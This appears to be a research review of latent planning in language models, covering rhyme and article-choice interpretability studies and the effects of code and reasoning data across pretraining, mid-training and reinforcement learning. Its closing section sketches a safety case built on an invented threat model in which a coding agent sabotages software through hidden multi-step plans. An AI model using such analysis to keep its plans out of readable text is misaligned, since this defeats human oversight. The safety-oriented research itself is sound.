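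Ordinary code only partly meets the conditions for this kind of learning. A nested call such as f(g(x)) resembles a two-step question because it does not name the intermediate value. But the final value is usually missing too, and the code in a repository is not ordered from short chains to long ones.

No published study appears to have varied the amount of ordinary code in pretraining and then measured how many dependent steps models can complete without writing them down. Petty and colleagues' multiple-choice arithmetic tests came closest, but models could answer some of those questions by estimating. A more direct experiment would pretrain matching models on different shares of code, with an equal amount of extra prose as a control, and teach them all the same invented facts. Researchers could then count the examples each model needs to learn two, three and four steps, to test whether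 code helps models learn unwritten steps from fewer examples.

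## Planning later words before writing them

A plan concerns text the model has not written yet, unlike a chain of lookups, where each hidden result depends on text the model has already read. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" needs "an" because "accountant" starts with a vowel sound, so a model that reliably gets such articles right probably represents the noun before it writes the article.

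In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define latent planning by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that

- causes the model to produce it somewhere beyond the next token (forward planning), and
- causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

Both conditions are causal, so decoding a future word from hidden states with a probe does not satisfy them. If a model always writes the same word, or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably decode many later tokens from its hidden states, but neither task needs a plan. "The capital of Texas is Austin" is a less obvious case. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later, which would meet the first condition. But "is" would come next whatever the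 capital was, so the representation probably doesn't influence that word.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the second line has to make sense and also end on a sound set by the first. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, at least sometimes chooses the rhyme first.

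Researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a language model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

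Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features had promoted "like", which introduces the comparison, and without them the line ended in "a powerful habit". This example therefore meets both conditions. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed both rhyme words and added a feature for "green", testing each position in the prompt separately. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

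These results show that a model can plan later words, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed some features. Outsiders cannot fully repeat the experiment because the model and the transcoder are proprietary.

### An article chosen for the noun after it

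Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar mechanisms in five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On sentences that needed "an", the 14-billion-parameter model chose it more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". The smaller models could get an earlier word wrong even when they could work out the later one. When a prompt said that 4 of 5 dogs had left, they could calculate that one remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

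In the largest model, the choice of "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" involves four steps:

1. The description activates features for accountants and accounting.
2. Those features activate others that promote "accountant", or its opening letters, as output.
3. These in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an", then "accountant".

To test whether the accountant features cause the choice of "an", Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero in sentences that the models had completed correctly. This made the models worse at choosing "an". In sentences that the models had got wrong, multiplying the planning features by five made the models much better at choosing "an", even those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features did not help. Changing the planning features in either way had little effect on sentences that needed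 "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the accountant features raise the probability of "an" directly. When they boosted these features while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker. They also consider it implausible that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, because they found the same kind of mechanism in "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number do not form a set phrase.

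### Little long-range planning in couplets

In these sentences, the model plans only one word ahead. To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models complete 985 couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it showed little sign of a plan when it began most lines. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, which supplied the sound to rhyme with.

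Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. In the largest models, the second line ended on the new sound up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from second lines written with and without this intervention, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. The intervention had changed the middle of the line, but not in a way that clearly prepared for the new rhyme.

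There were exceptions over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a particular upcoming word, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features while a model continued a children's story, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word. The result depended heavily on how strongly they activated the features.

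Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe planning as universal in the 23 open models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over many lines ending in a target sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference to the hidden state of a single token at the end of a new first line. In all but the weakest models, the second line then ended in the target sound about as often as the model normally rhymed.

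To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the models complete the second line. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" had originally ended in "trick". The models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line. When the second line had been written under the intervention, they completed it with the new rhyme at similar rates.

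Both studies included Qwen3 models, so their conclusions probably differ partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the line, which could have hidden a modest contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, but their test does not show when the preparation began. A model that retrieved the rhyme only three words before the end could still produce a phrase that fits it. The two results are compatible if small models prepare for a rhyme over a few words and seldom over a whole line.

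Maar and colleagues changed the hidden state at the last word of the first line, and this affected every model. It would also affect a model that doesn't plan ahead, because the change alters the sound the model later looks up to find a rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

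### Present at the line break but seldom used

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the information in models' hidden states with the information the models use. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. First, they trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the hidden state at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes at the words after the break. The average distance to the rhyme was eight tokens. On ordinary text, probes predicting that far ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the rhyme result did not reflect a general ability to see ahead.

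Ma and Rui then used patching. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the hidden state at one position from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and counted how many second lines then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentage that did when they replaced the hidden state at every layer, averaged over five pairs of prompts.

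| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3 27B clearly used the information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, patching the line break had the most effect in layer 33, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Patching the last word worked well in earlier layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30 as the effect at the line break rose. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Transferring only what these heads copied between the two positions changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, or 90% of the peak effect.

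The probes and the patches gave different results because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to choose the rhyme. In many models, attention may copy the sound of "fright" to the line break, but the model can still attend to "fright" itself when it reaches the end of the second line. If it does, replacing the copy at the line break doesn't change the rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, the later layers rely on the copy, so replacing it does change the rhyme.

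A near-zero result at the line break does not rule out planning elsewhere. The model might also combine information from the line break and the unchanged word, and the word could outweigh the patch. Because Ma and Rui counted only final rhymes, their patches test forward planning but not whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues' completion test provides some evidence of that preparation in Gemma-3 27B.

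Small models also show no sign of a plan at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the Claude experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In prompts that stopped just before the rhyme, interventions worked almost only at the final token. At the line break, adding a feature for a new rhyme word usually made it the first word of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged. In case that feature was the wrong one, Jacopin also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with one from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin says this limits where the Claude finding applies but does not refute it.

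### Planning while writing programs

Planning can also be tested in programs, where an early choice of method can determine the code that follows. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) examined Gemma-2-2B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They counted a feature as planning if it met two conditions. It had to promote a token that the model would write later, and suppressing it early had to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the program. This is looser than Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, because any change in between counts, even if the original tokens did not prepare for the later one.

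One task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. When the model was about to write "digits", a feature was already promoting "sort", which the model needed next to put the list in order. When the feature was suppressed, the model wrote a different program that didn't sort the digits and failed the tests.

Another of their examples, calculating a tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), is less convincing. Nainani and colleagues traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. This "find" appears to be in the opening instruction, before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. Attention cannot carry information from later words to earlier ones, so the hidden state there could not contain a plan for this particular formula. Suppressing the feature changed the answer, but many disturbances early in a prompt could do that.

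Nainani and colleagues analysed 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not clearly classify the other 36. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If it were equally likely to fail on either kind, all six failures would be on planning tasks only about 1% of the time. However, the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

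The base model also planned in many of the tasks it failed, but often towards the wrong token. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines plans more than it creates them. This fits Maar and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their planning measures, although base models also showed some planning.

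When Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned model the carrot line, it replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no features that met both of their criteria for planning. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the final word, which they classify as improvisation. Training on large amounts of code may explain why a model plans in code, but these results can't establish that. The study tested only a few couplets, and a program and a poem differ in many ways besides how often a model has seen similar text.

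### How far ahead, and what training rewards

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead the information in hidden states extends. They trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and, separately, on finding a path through a network of numbered points. Another neural network compressed the hidden states into a limited set of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the code for the prompt, A, and the code for the state that determines a later token, B:

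I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

This is zero if the two codes are unrelated, and it grows as one becomes more informative about the other.

The information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens on the grammar, but stayed high along the route on the path task. For short paths, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest the model may partly work backwards from the goal. The hidden states also contained more information about a correct route the model did not take than about a dead end: 7.6 times as much for short paths and 1.45 times as much for long ones.

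Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared ordinary next-token training with training to predict several future tokens at once. Predicting several tokens raised accuracy on long paths from 60% to 85% but did not consistently extend the planning horizon across tasks. Mutual information measures association without establishing causation, so none of these measurements meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

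A larger change to training had a clearer effect on performance. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a model feed its hidden states back into its input for several steps before writing each token, and trained those states to predict the tokens ahead. Accuracy on full-sized Sudoku puzzles rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding the same number of blank "pause" tokens gave no improvement on these puzzles, so extra computation alone was not enough. The training puzzles were the same as before, which shows that training data is only one influence on look-ahead. Like other latent-reasoning designs, the method also raises the limit on how much a model can compute without writing out its steps.

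### What this says about training data

The differences between model families do not show which data produces planning, because Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 differ in architecture, size and training corpus. Code, mathematics and reasoning text made up more than 40% of Llama 3's corpus, yet the 70-billion-parameter model did not use the line break, so that much formal data is not sufficient for this mechanism. Gemma-3 12B did not use it either, although it was presumably trained on a mixture similar to that of the 27-billion-parameter model, so size or the amount of training probably matters too.

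No published experiment appears to vary the amount of code or formal data in pretraining and then test for latent planning. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on different formal data (the grammar and the path task), but tested each model only on the task it had learned. Their results therefore show that training on a task that rewards look-ahead can produce it, but not whether it transfers to ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues noted in August 2026 that nobody had yet studied formal warm-ups with the standard tools for tracking a network's internal structure during training.

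The nearest link between code and preparation for later tokens comes from Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They removed features one at a time from Gemma 2 2B and compared the effects on later tokens with the effect on the next one:

Q = (dᵢ₊₂ + dᵢ₊₃ + …) / dᵢ₊₁

Here i is the position of the feature, and dⱼ is how much removing it changes the model's prediction for token j. A high Q means the feature matters mainly for later tokens. Features related to code and other formal text were more likely than others to have a very high or very low Q. This makes sense for code, where a model may need to record how deeply nested a bracket is long before closing it.

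Such a record is useful later, but it is not a plan for a particular word. Rofin and colleagues found that features with a high Q contributed less than others to predicting tokens up to five places ahead. They take this as strong evidence for an idea from *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), that models seem to look ahead because the features they need for the next token also happen to be informative about later ones. The 2024 study found little deliberate preparation in models the size of GPT-2 but more in larger models, so a result from a model with 2 billion parameters may not hold in larger ones. Rofin and colleagues also did not vary the training data.

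Two older results are suggestive but don't directly test whether pretraining on code affects internal planning. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) reports that probes could predict the state of a program one and two steps beyond what the model had written. This shows that the information can be decoded from the model, but the paper doesn't compare it with a model trained on other text. In *Plansformer* (2022), CodeT5, a model pretrained on code, produced valid plans for rearranging blocks 90% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 32% for T5, a model pretrained on natural language. But these plans were written out in a notation that resembles code, so CodeT5's advantage could come from familiarity with the format.

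Code could still plausibly teach planning, because programs contain many early tokens that depend on later ones. For example, an import line at the top of a file may name a library used only much further down. A model that represents what the program will do can predict that line better. Prose has similar dependencies, such as the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word, but they are often shorter.

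Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining on any text may be a weak way to teach planning, because the model always continues from the correct text. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it gets a small penalty at that token and then continues from "an" anyway. Likewise, if it fails to predict an import, it still predicts the rest of the file with the import in place. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, and a program without the import fails. They therefore expect reinforcement learning to put more pressure on models to plan.

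## When the data is introduced and whether later training preserves its effect

If reinforcement learning puts more pressure on models to plan than pretraining does, a model that saw little code at first might gain the missing ability later. Alternatively, the later stages might only bring out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Earlier results are mixed. A cooldown removed most of the advantage of code in Aryabumi and colleagues' small models, but stack sequences helped most at the start of training and not at all at the end. Several newer studies follow models through more stages of training, although most of them vary worked mathematics rather than code.

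### A lead that more fine-tuning did not close

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline was trained only on a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens were questions with reasoned answers. These came from a large, varied collection with mostly short answers for one model, a small collection of long solutions by stronger models for another, and both collections for the third. All four models were then fine-tuned on the long solutions. The table gives their average scores.

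| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small set of long solutions | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

Akter and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the baseline and to the model with both sets. The baseline averaged 37.9% on eight tests and the other model averaged 56.7%. This gap of 18.8 percentage points is the paper's headline figure of 19%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the baseline scored 12.3% and the other model 45.2%.

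The gap between the two models narrowed during reinforcement learning, from 20.8 to 18.7 points on the same eight tests, although the paper describes it as widening at every stage. Reinforcement learning raised the baseline's score by less than 2 points and barely changed the other model's. The lead therefore came from the first two stages, and the experiment provides little evidence about what a long reinforcement-learning run could do for the weaker model.

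Part of the lead also seems to come from the baseline getting worse during later training. Before fine-tuning, the two models were less than 4 points apart on the knowledge test MMLU, with the baseline at 61.7%. After all the training, the baseline scored 41.1% and the other model 72.9%. The test procedure changed between stages, but the baseline probably didn't lack the knowledge, since it had answered many more of these questions correctly before. MMLU accounts for 4 points of the 18.7-point lead.

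Akter and colleagues doubled the baseline's fine-tuning to see whether it could catch up with the other models. Its score rose from 29.9 to 34.0, which closed more than half of the gap to the weakest of them but only a fifth of the gap to the best. About three quarters of the remaining gap to the weakest model came from a single programming test, and the baseline scored slightly higher than that model in science.

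All the models had the same number of pretraining tokens, so the comparison is fair in total compute, but it is much less fair in reasoning data. The models given reasoning data in pretraining saw 200 billion tokens of it there. The fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, with long solutions averaging a little over 10,000 tokens each, or roughly 50 billion tokens in total. Even with doubled fine-tuning, the baseline therefore saw only about 100 billion tokens of reasoning data, half of what the other models saw in pretraining alone, and those models were fine-tuned as well. The result shows that a small amount of reasoning data in fine-tuning does not replace a large amount in pretraining, though an equally large amount in fine-tuning might have.

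The baseline's general corpus already contained code and mathematics, so the experiment does not test a model without code. Only about a fifth of the added reasoning data was code, and more than half was mathematics.

Poorly chosen fine-tuning data can also erase the advantage gained from reasoning data in pretraining. Akter and colleagues' three reasoning-trained models averaged 32.3 in mathematics when fine-tuned on the large, varied set instead of the long solutions. The baseline, which saw no reasoning data in pretraining but was fine-tuned on the long solutions, averaged 42.8.

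### What reinforcement learning can build on

The pretraining data of commercial models is undisclosed, so it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning has taught them something new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the text themselves. They used arithmetic word problems similar to Ye, Xu and colleagues' problems about classrooms and backpacks. Each problem has a known number of operations and a setting such as a zoo or a school. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, each with a written solution, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

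They measured success on one attempt (pass@1) and the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts (pass@128). If p is the probability of solving a problem on any one attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). If training raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises twelvefold, but pass@128 hardly changes. Researchers use the term sharpening for training that makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find.

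On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. It could extend the model's abilities to longer problems if the practice problems were of the right difficulty. Practice on 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. When the practice problems were too easy or too hard, the reward soon stopped rising. This may explain why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities. Those who found that it adds nothing mostly tested ordinary mathematics and programming, while those who found large gains used artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

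A higher pass@128 after reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily show that the model gained a new ability, because the training may have only made a very rare success more common, one that pretraining had already made possible. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@128 of about 1%. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, its pass@128 rises to 72%.

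A second experiment measured how much exposure to school problems the model needs before reinforcement learning. The pretraining text contained zoo problems of every length, but school problems with only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, the model did not learn to solve long school problems. With 1%, or about 100 million tokens, it learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations.

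The 1% figure depends on what the examples contain. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, school problems were again 0.1% of pretraining but came in all lengths, and reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on them even when it used only zoo problems. The zoo problems taught the underlying arithmetic in every case, so these thresholds are for applying a familiar skill in a new setting. A model that had never seen anything like a loop or a changing variable might need far more examples.

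Reinforcement learning also added less when models had more practice in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the longest problems in pretraining and kept reinforcement learning the same. Final scores rose with that share, but reinforcement learning added the most, more than 22 points on the hardest tests, when the share was only 20%.

The last comparison concerned mid-training. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed amount of compute between ordinary next-token training on solutions with up to 14 operations and reinforcement learning on the same range of problems. They converted the cost of reinforcement learning into training tokens:

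equivalent tokens ≈ (5/3) × problems × attempts per problem × length of each attempt

With 102,400 problems, six attempts each and 2,048 tokens per attempt, this calculation gives 2.1 billion tokens. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a combination of mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. The best combination for these problems used most of the compute for reinforcement learning. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@1 was highest when most of the compute went to mid-training.

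With larger budgets, the advantage of combining mid-training with reinforcement learning partly disappeared. From 8.4 billion equivalent tokens upwards, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, although the combination still had the best pass@1. Mid-training on worked solutions therefore seems to reduce the search the model needs to do during reinforcement learning, but the model can eventually do that search with a larger budget, at least in a setting this simple.

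### Single facts, written chains and an early start

Huang and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of training between single facts and written chains of reasoning. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some also appeared in chains. The tests used chains with at least one fact that had appeared only on its own. The best share of single facts was generally larger when the chains were longer or covered a larger portion of the facts.

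The effect of length is surprising, because long chains would seem to require more practice with long chains. An analysis of a simplified model suggests that using a fact in a new chain requires both recalling the fact and linking it to others. The analysis also suggests that written chains teach linking but give direct practice in recall too, mainly at the first step, where the setup matches a single-fact example.

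Suppose there are 100 facts. If two-step chains use 50 of them, half of the chains' training signal concerns the first step, so each of the 50 facts gets about 1% of the signal as first-step practice. If four-step chains use 80 facts, a quarter of the signal concerns the first step, and each fact gets about 0.3%. Training on single facts has to supply the rest of this practice. The formula that Huang and colleagues derived puts the best weight for single facts at 50% in the first case and 61% in the second.

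The difference is modest, and in the experiments with a full transformer layer, a wide range of mixtures often did nearly as well as the best one. The models also wrote out every step, so the result does not apply directly to unwritten reasoning, where extra steps require far more training data.

Huang and colleagues also pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on different mixes of mathematical web pages and worked solutions. After 10 billion tokens of training, prediction loss on the solutions to GSM8K word problems was 1.785 with web pages alone. The loss was lowest, at 1.608, when worked solutions made up 20% of the data. With worked solutions alone it was 7.513, because training repeated the same 277 million tokens about 36 times and the model overfitted.

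Huang and colleagues then kept worked solutions at 20% of all training data but introduced them later. Loss was 1.744 when the solutions were included from the start, 1.771 when they began after 40% of training, and 2.411 when they began after 80%. The researchers recommend mixing in reasoning data from the beginning. But a later start also makes the solutions a larger share of the remaining data. In the last case, the final fifth of training consisted entirely of solutions, and the earlier experiment had shown that models do badly when trained on solutions alone. A moderate delay raised loss only slightly, and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning would remove the difference.

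### Preparing a finished model in mid-training

The best evidence that later training can supply what earlier training lacked comes from two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. The Qwen model improved on every kind of problem tracked, and its answers gradually grew longer. The Llama model gained little and got worse on GSM8K. It typically began with a final answer and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

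Wang and colleagues suspected a difference in pretraining, which neither company had fully disclosed. They trained the Llama model on another 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages before reinforcement learning. One carefully filtered collection led to large gains, while FineMath led to only marginal gains and the same repetitive answers. Long worked solutions helped further but made reinforcement learning unstable. Gradually raising the length limit and using a fuller prompt, which told the model to think before answering, made training steadier.

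The full recipe trained the Llama model on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more as the rate fell. Its score rose from 30.5% to 56.1% on GSM8K and from 7.4% to 25.8% on MATH500. After further training with reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions matched Qwen2.5 3B in mathematics.

In the first stage, only 2.5% of the tokens were code and another 10% were text mixed with code, while 72.5% were mathematical web pages. The second stage had no separate category for code. If Llama 3.2 3B was pretrained on a mixture like Llama 3's, then a large share of formal data in pretraining was not enough to prepare it for reinforcement learning.

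Mid-training may have partly taught the model a habit rather than an ability. Worked solutions teach a model to reason before it states its answer, and reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. Many of the long solutions also came from stronger models, and Wang and colleagues tested the result only on mathematics.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, report a similar gain for Llama 3 8B. They used a much larger model to insert explanatory thoughts into web and mathematics text, then trained the Llama model to produce such thoughts, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. After a final round of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it averaged 38% on five reasoning tests, compared with 12% with that final round alone. Mid-training on the same kind of text without the thoughts gave less than half the 38% score,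 so additional mathematics and web text alone does not explain the gain, much of which may come from the larger model's reasoning.

*OctoThinker* and *Front-Loading Reasoning* are compatible, although they seem to reach opposite conclusions, because they used different amounts of data late in training. Wang and colleagues used 220 billion tokens at that stage, about as many as the 200 billion tokens of reasoning data that Akter and colleagues put into pretraining. Akter and colleagues' baseline, which failed to catch up, had at most half that amount.

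Both studies also found effects that showed up in ordinary tests only after further training. The Llama model scored about the same after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training, but the longer version did better after reinforcement learning. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, adding the long solutions to the large, varied set made no difference to scores after pretraining but raised them by 4.25 points after fine-tuning. That gain may partly reflect familiarity, because the fine-tuning used the same long solutions. Still, most of the mixture experiments on code stopped before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so they could have missed a similar benefit.

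### Code in fine-tuning

A small amount of code can still change a finished model, but the effects vary by task and model. In *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 1,706 Python problems with verified solutions. The average score on five question-answering tests rose for all six, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Mathematics scores improved in four models and programming scores in only three. Qwen3 gained 1.4 points in mathematics and lost 6.5 in programming, while Gemma 2 gained 0.5 in programming and lost 3.0 in mathematics.

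The same examples had opposite effects on closely related models. Training on routine implementation tasks raised accuracy on medium-difficulty mathematics by 7.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 1.9 points in Llama 3.2 3B. For problems that build a solution from smaller subproblems, the changes were −2.9 and +1.9 points, respectively.

The 107 small updates on Python are unlikely to have taught these models a general reasoning skill, especially since they made one model much worse at Python. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that changes in how the models present their answers could explain some of the results. They also did not compare the results with fine-tuning on an equal amount of prose, so even the consistent gain in question answering may not come from code. The study shows how easily late training can move scores by a few points, as much as many pretraining experiments attribute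 to code.

### What to expect from a model trained on little code

If pretraining sets lasting limits, a model that saw little code should stay behind models that saw more after any realistic amount of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning should make it more reliable on problems it can already solve, but its reward should stop rising on tasks that need many dependent steps, such as tracing the execution of a long program. If later training can make up for most of the gap, the same model should start behind and then catch up during mid-training. The main effect of seeing little code early would be the extra tokens this takes.

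For written mathematics, the evidence favours the second prediction, provided the later training uses a large amount of data. A few million fine-tuning examples did not close the gap, but 220 billion tokens of mid-training apparently did. At that scale the dispute is partly about terminology, since mid-training is still next-token prediction on a different mixture. The Llama result also comes from mathematics data, so it does not show that late code can replace early code.

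The first prediction is more plausible for a model trained on no code at all. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs some relevant pretraining data to build on, but very little. Real corpora rarely contain no code, because web pages about mathematics and computing include snippets of it, and even 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 150 billion tokens. A model pretrained on a low share of code would therefore probably learn to program well with later training. It is less certain that the model would also reason better on other subjects, because that benefit was small in the pretraining experiments.

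Later training may help less with reasoning that a model does not write out. In nearly all of these experiments, the models could write out their steps, so later training could help by making them write more or in a better order. A model that has to answer immediately cannot gain in this way. Stack practice at the end of pretraining did not help, and GPT-4o could not combine separately fine-tuned facts without writing out its steps. But the stack models were small, and nobody has tried using hundreds of billions of late tokens to improve unwritten reasoning. A model trained on little code might therefore catch up in written mathematics but still manage fewer reasoning steps before it starts to write.

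## Curating training data to limit or document planning ability in a safety case

It would be easier to argue that a model is safe if it could do little reasoning before it starts to write, because its plans would have to appear in text that people can read. If developers could produce such a model by choosing its training data, they could cite that choice in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and AI developers now publish similar documents.

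### Arguing that a system is unable to do harm

One kind of safety case rests on an inability argument, which *Safety Cases* (2024) describes as the claim that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous even if anyone could download them and remove every restriction. This argument is attractive because it does not depend on the model's goals or its users' intentions. For example, a model that cannot design a pathogen will not produce one, regardless of either.

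A red team (people who think like attackers) first lists the ways users or the model itself could cause serious harm. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out anything on the list. Developers fine-tune the model on these tasks and show that it still fails. They also need evidence that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability during use, and that the red team is good enough at finding dangerous strategies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of this type built on red lines, capabilities the system must not have, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the approach to cyber attacks.

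No developer could plausibly argue that a current frontier model is unable to plan, since planning is much of what makes an agent useful. The narrower claim that the model cannot work out a long plan without writing it down might hold. The outline below is for an invented case, with an invented number of decisions, in which a coding agent might sabotage a company's software through many small changes.

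| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of this kind takes at least six dependent decisions made in advance | Attempts by the red team |
| The agent cannot chain six decisions in its hidden states | Proxy tasks that it has to answer without writing any reasoning |
| It still cannot do so after practice | Fine-tuning on the proxy tasks with increasing amounts of data |
| It will not gain the ability in use | Repeat tests after each update, with every tool it will have |
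| A plan for such sabotage would therefore have to appear in its writing | The four claims above |

The second, third and fourth rows concern unwritten planning. Data curation could support the second and third: a developer might argue that the agent saw little text that teaches chaining, so its failure on the tests reflects a real gap in ability rather than a one-off poor performance. Someone would still have to read what the agent writes, and the safety case would need a separate argument for that.

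The second row is the hardest to determine because the number of steps a model can manage depends on the material. In Greenblatt's tests, models could chain more facts when the prompt supplied them than when they had to recall them. An agent's plan would probably draw on both supplied and recalled facts.

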